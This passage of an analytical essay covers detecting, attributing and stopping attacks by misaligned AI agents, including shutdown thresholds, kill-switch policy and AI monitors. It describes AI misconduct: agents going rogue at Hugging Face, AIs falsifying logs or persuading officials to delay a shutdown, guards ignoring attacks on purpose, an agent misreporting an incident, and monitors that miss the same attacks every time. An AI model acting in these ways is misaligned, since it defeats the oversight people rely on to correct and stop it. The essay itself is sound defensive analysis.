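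In this model, better evidence can make things worse. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When they find it in an attack, they can be certain who was responsible. But when an attack comes from North Korean servers without the code, they are less sure than before that North Korea was responsible, so they retaliate less often.

| | Before the discovery | After it |
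|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack gives conclusive evidence | 0% | 25% |
| Chance that it gives only a suspicious sign | 75% | 50% |
| Chance of a suspicious sign with no attack | 25% | 25% |
| How often the victim retaliates after a suspicious sign | 67% | 33% |
| How often the attacker attacks | 25% | 33% |

The last two rows follow from the payoffs that Baliga and colleagues chose for their example. Developers could create the same problem if they learned to recognise their own models' activity in logs. A match would be excellent evidence, but officials might treat the lack of a match as proof that no AI was involved. By contrast, reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose source is obvious always help in Baliga and colleagues' model.

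Rid and Buchanan are sceptical of this kind of mathematics and criticise Axelrod and Iliev's model of cyber conflict for false precision. Axelrod also worked on the blame game. The criticism is fair if someone uses these formulas to predict what a government will do, since nobody can measure C or g. But the hiding effect doesn't depend on exact values, and the 1998 mistake is the sort of error we would expect from it.

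### When the suspect may be an AI

With a misaligned AI, each of Lin's questions gets a different kind of answer.

| Question | Human hackers | A misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Often a hijacked one | Often many at once |
| Who operated it? | A person with habits and a past | A copy of a model that thousands of customers may also use |
| Who is responsible? | A government, a gang or an individual | A developer, a customer, a person who gave it instructions, or nobody who intended the harm |

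Many of the usual clues to an attacker's identity disappear when the attacker is an AI. It has no daily work breaks or personal photos for investigators to trace. If nobody ordered the attack, intelligence agencies have no order to intercept. There may also be no disgruntled aide to confess, although another copy of the AI or a human helper might. A clue left by one copy may reveal which model attacked without revealing whether other copies are involved.

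Developers may have better evidence than any of this. If a company hosts the model, its logs can contain the attack itself, the account that started it and sometimes the model's written reasoning. If defenders capture a copy's weights, they can compare the file with known models in minutes. Both could make attribution much faster than in the human cases, but somebody has to know which company to ask. After Hugging Face cut off its intruders, it took another week for OpenAI to learn that they were its own agents, even though both companies were willing to help. There may be no company that holds logs for an open-weight model running on a stolen server, and a misaligned AI inside its developer's network might be able to edit the logs there.

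An AI could also frame a state. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers tend to imitate whoever is already aggressive and easy to identify. Suppose investigators initially think a hostile state is 60 times as likely to be responsible as an AI acting alone. If they then found evidence that fits an AI ten times better, the state would still be six times as likely to be responsible. After the first proven AI attack, people would suspect AIs more, and states could start blaming rogue AIs for their own attacks.

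### What RAND's players did without a name

In the RAND crisis exercise, Smith and colleagues tested experienced people in this position, giving them information at two meetings a week apart in the game.

| | First meeting | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| What they knew | Someone had attacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems in the United States, and other countries reported similar attacks | Uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories |
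| What they didn't know | Who did it, and whether more attacks were coming | What the agents wanted, and how to communicate with them |
| What they argued about | Confronting China or asking for its help | How to counterattack, and which systems to shut down first |

The players could not both confront China and ask for its help, though Smith and colleagues don't list any responses that the players refused to make. Blaming terrorists would also have called for China's help, as part of a broad coalition. Until the players knew who had attacked, they could fully commit only to steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting networks and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and drones.

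The players also said that, while they waited, uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. This pressure is dangerous when combined with a false clue, because it is greatest when there is the least evidence.

In the scenario, the players were told who was really responsible after a week. Ukraine attributed NotPetya faster, but it already had an obvious suspect. For an attacker that nobody had seen before, a week seems optimistic. The players noted that the government would depend on network owners for information about what the agents were doing, and might need AI companies' experts to analyse the agents. Some wanted a way to quickly trace an agent to its origin or owner. Players also suggested setting up a channel to Beijing beforehand, which could shorten the response even if the investigation took just as long.

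### A pandemic that nobody traces to an AI

If an AI caused a pandemic, people might never find out. Investigators would first have to show that the disease didn't arise naturally, a question that is still disputed for COVID-19. They would then have to find the laboratory that made the virus. Even if they did, a virus designed by an AI need not look any different from one designed by a person, and the laboratory's staff might believe they had been filling a routine order.

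The remaining evidence would be in an AI company's records. The authorities would learn of it only if the company had kept the conversations, searched them, recognised the relevant ones and reported them. If each step had a 70% chance of success, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. An attacker could lower the chance further by spreading the work over several accounts and models, so that no single conversation looked alarming. The company might also be reluctant to search, for fear of what it would find.

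This argument is strongest for an AI that only gives advice. An AI that carries out an attack itself has to pay for materials, equipment and deliveries, and each supplier has records that the AI may not be able to change. The flask in the anthrax case shows that physical evidence can survive for years. But the FBI took nearly seven years to name the culprit, the man in charge of the flask, even though he worked in a government laboratory and had colleagues to interview.

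Doctors could treat patients and distribute vaccines without knowing who started the pandemic. They might even end it while the AI responsible was still operating, possibly helping to develop the vaccine.

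## How to act before the evidence is complete

The freight company spent twelve days ruling out an accident, identifying its agent and deciding to shut it down. It had time for this if the point of no return was day 90. If it was day 61, the company would have had to act on a suspicion, and its directors would have needed to know how strong that suspicion had to be.

### When suspicion is enough

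Acting has a cost, C, which the company pays whether or not there is an attack. If there is one, acting averts a loss, L. With a probability p of an attack, the company can expect to avert p × L, so acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. Hence the company should act when:

p > C ÷ L

L is the damage the attack would do multiplied by how much the action raises the chance of preventing it, so L is usually smaller than the full damage.

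Suppose a successful attack would do $50 million of damage. Freezing the agent's purchasing account for a day costs $5,000 in late orders and raises the chance of stopping an attack by 20 percentage points, which is worth $10 million if an attack is under way. The company should therefore freeze the account if the probability of an attack is above 0.05%. Shutting the agent down for two days costs $4 million. With the account already frozen, a shutdown adds another 60 points, worth $30 million, so the company should shut the agent down if the probability is above about 13%.

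In the earlier example, four weak signs raised the probability of an attack to 0.8%. That easily justifies freezing the account but not shutting down the agent.

The company could also wait for its engineers. Suppose they will have a definite answer in three days. Shutting down now costs C for certain. Waiting costs nothing if there is no attack, but if there is one, the company still pays C and also suffers an extra loss, W, because the attacker had three more days. The company should shut down now only if:

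p > C ÷ (C + W)

For the same evidence against the agent, the threshold for acting depends on how much time is left. If the point of no return is weeks away, waiting might reduce the chance of stopping the attack by only two percentage points. W is then $1 million, and the company should wait unless it is at least 80% sure the agent is attacking. If the three days would use up the whole margin, W is $30 million and the threshold falls to 12%. If the company thinks there is a one-in-four chance that this will happen, the threshold is 35%.

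The rule doesn't help anyone decide which alarms to act on when the possible loss is enormous. If the damage were $1 trillion, the same shutdown would be worthwhile at any probability above one in 150,000. The company already thinks one in 10,000 agents is an attacker, so it would have to shut down every agent before seeing any warning sign. That is a good argument against giving an agent so much power.

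### The cost of false alarms

A company that acted whenever the probability reached 13% would shut down six or seven innocent agents for every attacker. Each mistake would cost $4 million and make people slower to believe the next alarm, as the false submarine reports did at Pearl Harbor. If this loss of trust costs F, the rule becomes:

p > (C + F) ÷ (L + F)

If F is $3 million, the threshold for a shutdown rises from 13% to 21%. An attacker could push it higher by setting off false alarms until the staff stopped responding.

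The company can bring the threshold back down by making shutdowns cheaper. If practice and good backups cut the cost of a shutdown from $4 million to $1 million, the threshold falls from 21% to 12%, even if the loss of trust stays the same.

A lower threshold for acting also saves time. An analyst who starts with a one in 10,000 probability that there is an attacker, and sees independent signs that are each three times as likely if there is one, needs seven signs to pass 13% and 11 to pass 90%. If a new sign appears every five days, waiting for 90% takes 20 days longer, which would use up most of the freight company's 25-day margin.

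### What defenders must know before each response

| Response | What defenders must know first |
|---|---|
| Save the logs and copy the affected systems | That something is odd |
| Revoke the agent's access, disconnect it or suspend it | Which system is involved |
| Warn other possible victims | What they should look for |
| Retrain the model or put it back to work | Why it acted |
| Shut down data centres or networks | Where the AI is running, and that narrower steps won't stop it |
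| Punish or retaliate | Who was responsible |

Saving evidence and cutting off access make sense whether the cause is an accident or an attack, so defenders can do both while they investigate. A playbook from AI Investigations (2026) recommends the mildest step that stops the harm. Responders first revoke the passwords and payment rights the agent uses, which leaves it running but unable to do much. If that isn't enough, they disconnect it from the network, and then suspend it with its memory intact so investigators can still examine it.

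If an attack is a serious possibility, responders should prepare all the steps and take them together. Taking them one at a time is sensible with a malfunction, but an attacker might notice the first lost password and use the next ten minutes to warn its copies or destroy records.

Broader shutdowns require more information. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, say that whoever orders one may need to know where the incident is coming from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that switch and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A company can't know beforehand where an attack will start, but it can prepare some of the other information, such as an up-to-date phone number for every data centre it rents.

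### Two false nuclear alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters and other US command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, saw no missiles, and concluded within about seven minutes that the alarm was false. It had been caused by a training scenario that got into the live warning system.

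On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he hadn't been certain. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't trust the new satellite system, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

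Under the decision rule, retaliating on warnings like these is almost never justified. C is the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. L is comparatively small, because retaliation can't save cities that missiles are already approaching, and submarines could still retaliate later. C may even be larger than L, in which case no probability is high enough to justify retaliating.

The 1979 check is a good model for defenders against an AI, because the officers used evidence that the faulty display couldn't alter. Petrov's reasoning about size is riskier to copy, because a nuclear attacker has to strike with many missiles at once, while a misaligned AI may well begin with something as small as one stray charge.

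Reversible steps can cause trouble too. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the 1979 alarm. A government that suddenly disconnects its networks should tell its rivals why, or they may think it is preparing for war.

### The plans that exist

People have been asking for agreed triggers since at least 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues) recommended that the US government decide what would activate its emergency plans, hold regular drills and define each agency's role. Somani and colleagues (2025) recommended that AI developers write and practise escalation protocols, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants also listed pre-agreed thresholds among their priorities.

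Gruetzemacher goes further and matches the response to the kind of incident. For accidents he recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset, like the halts that stop stock trading when prices crash. For a deliberate attack he recommends *escalation*, in which officials take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He divides the steps into three classes:

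| Class | Typical response to an attack | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | At most about one data centre |
| 1 | Cutting networks and access to computing power | Regional or national |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic damage, accepted to prevent something worse |

The main difficulty is that defenders must know whether they face an accident or an attack before they can choose between the two approaches. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection and verification, and investigators of the Iberian blackout took 50 days to publish a detailed explanation. A reasonable compromise is to let a circuit breaker act first and not reset it until somebody has ruled out an attack. This would work for Class 0 and some of Class 1, but Gruetzemacher thinks automatic cut-offs are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm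 would do too much damage.

Governments have made more progress on reporting than on stopping an AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare several sets of rules:

| Rules | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
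| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours for safety incidents |

OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face within 13 hours, so a report that met any of these deadlines could have come too late to prevent this, though it might still have helped the next victim. China has official guidance on AI emergencies that covers prevention through recovery and defines four levels of severity, but Zhang and colleagues think its measures for reducing catastrophic risk during development are underdeveloped.

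A government can stop a model quickly if the developer cooperates. On 12 June 2026, US officials telephoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down its most advanced models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The officials cited an unspecified national security concern. The order banned use by foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the shutdown frustrated customers in cybersecurity and technology.

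Several officials told the Inquirer that a document from Amazon describing the danger was misleading, because an OpenAI model had the same capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls at the end of the month and that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5. The episode suggests that a government can decide very quickly without good evidence, and that defenders may lose useful tools when it does. It wasn't a test of stopping a misaligned AI, because the models hadn't escaped anyone's control.

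An AI whose operator can't or won't help would be much harder to stop. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that US authorities couldn't lawfully cut the power to such a system fast enough. They would first have to find the servers and then probably go through the courts. Backup power might keep the data centre running anyway, as it did in two recent cases where data centres lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues add that an AI could cause many of these delays itself by falsifying the logs or persuading the people who would order the shutdown.

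In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the act would let the government quickly order a dangerous AI switched off. Other proposals followed in Congress and California. None had become law by late November. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (Bureau of AI) warns that undefined triggers could leave people exposed. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

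AI companies can usually act faster than governments because they control the machines. Besides its rule about pausing within 30 minutes, OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. It has also shown that it will sometimes accept a costly delay. It paused training for two weeks after the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

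### AI systems as defenders

An AI system that guards other AIs could shorten the time it takes to detect and respond to incidents. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for an incident after each step an agent takes. In tests on three kinds of agent, it detected more than 90% of incidents and cleaned up more than 95%. It also writes a new rule after each incident to prevent a repeat.

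AIR relies on the agent itself to judge whether its last action caused an incident and to carry out the clean-up. This is fine for an agent that has copied a sensitive file by mistake, but a misaligned agent could report that nothing went wrong. The guard therefore has to be a separate system from the agent.

Even a separate monitor may miss the same attacks every time it runs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of the AI monitoring that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight every time and missed 20 every time. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack on each try, it would miss a given attack all ten times only about once in 1,000. Running the same monitor again therefore adds little, and a different kind of monitor would probably help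 more.

If the guard and the attacker come from the same developer, they may share a flaw from training. In the worst case, the guard has the same aims as the attacker and ignores the attack on purpose. Using models from several developers reduces this risk, and so do simple tools that don't use AI, such as a fixed spending limit.

A guard saves little time if it has to wait for a directors' meeting, so people have to give it some authority in advance. They can use the decision rule to choose which powers to grant first. The freight company could let a guard freeze an account or suspend an agent for an hour, and the order would lapse unless a person extended it, so a mistake would do little harm. The guard shouldn't be able to delete logs or switch off other guards, because a misaligned guard could use those powers to help an attack.

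### Would defenders need drastic measures?

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even powerful, well-meaning AIs would often fail to stop dangerous ones. Attacking may be easier than defending, the good AIs may have too few resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them do what is necessary. The best defence may be to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, which is hard to do once one exists. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough.

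The options Byrnes thinks might work are extreme. They include forcibly preventing anyone from building AI with general human-level abilities, letting friendly AIs defend the world without people being able to correct them, and building a defence system on an enormous scale. If he is right, response time could be very long even after everyone understands the danger, because nobody would approve the response.

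Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* starts from a more hopeful idea. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, they might expect to keep at least 99% of the influence in the long run. Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor, who imagined people dividing into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI. By symmetry, no group should end up with less influence than the AI.

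The assumption that people can copy a misaligned AI's plan may not hold, because the AI would hide its plan and people can't copy what they haven't seen. They may also be unable to copy a plan they don't understand. An honest AI could understand it for them, but if that AI does only what its users approve of, it may have to pass up complicated strategies that a less obedient rival would use.

Copying is also the wrong response to some attacks. If an AI releases a pathogen, releasing another one doesn't help. The strategy-stealing argument therefore works best for a long competition over money and influence. Byrnes's concern that attack is easier than defence is more relevant to a single act that nobody can undo.

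Defenders may not need his extreme measures against every attacker. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* says it is plausible that the first misaligned AIs to try for power will be no stronger than humanity, so ordinary defences could be enough to stop them. Drastic measures would have to pass the same test as any other response, and their downsides are so large that a suspicion about one agent would rarely justify them.

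### Slowing the attacker, seeing sooner or deciding sooner

Adding a day to the time to irreversible harm increases the margin as much as cutting a day from detection or response, but the three changes don't have the same effect on the chance of success. The table uses the earlier example, in which the attack takes 30 days, the response takes ten and the mean detection time is 20. In the last column, the attack leaves nothing to find until day 25, and the mean detection time of 20 days runs from that day. The extra ten days of delay come after that first sign.

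| Improvement | Chance of being in time if signs appear from day 0 | If the first sign appears on day 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 0% |
| Slow the attacker by ten days | 78% | 22% |
| Halve the mean detection time | 86% | 0% |
| Cut the response from ten days to two | 75% | 14% |
| All three | 98% | 73% |

Better detection is the most effective single improvement against an attack that gives usable warning, but it is useless against one that doesn't. A company that doesn't know which kind it will face should not spend its whole budget on detectors.

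The improvements can also interfere with one another. A more sensitive detector may produce more false alarms, which make people slower to act. Slowing the attacker usually slows honest work too. If a person has to approve every purchase of computing capacity, the freight company has to wait for approval even on days when nobody is attacking it.

Deciding sooner is often the easiest improvement to make first. It mostly requires people to agree on who may take each step and how sure they must be, and then to practise. This week, the freight company could give its night-shift engineer permission to freeze the agent's account, while a new detector might take months to build and test.
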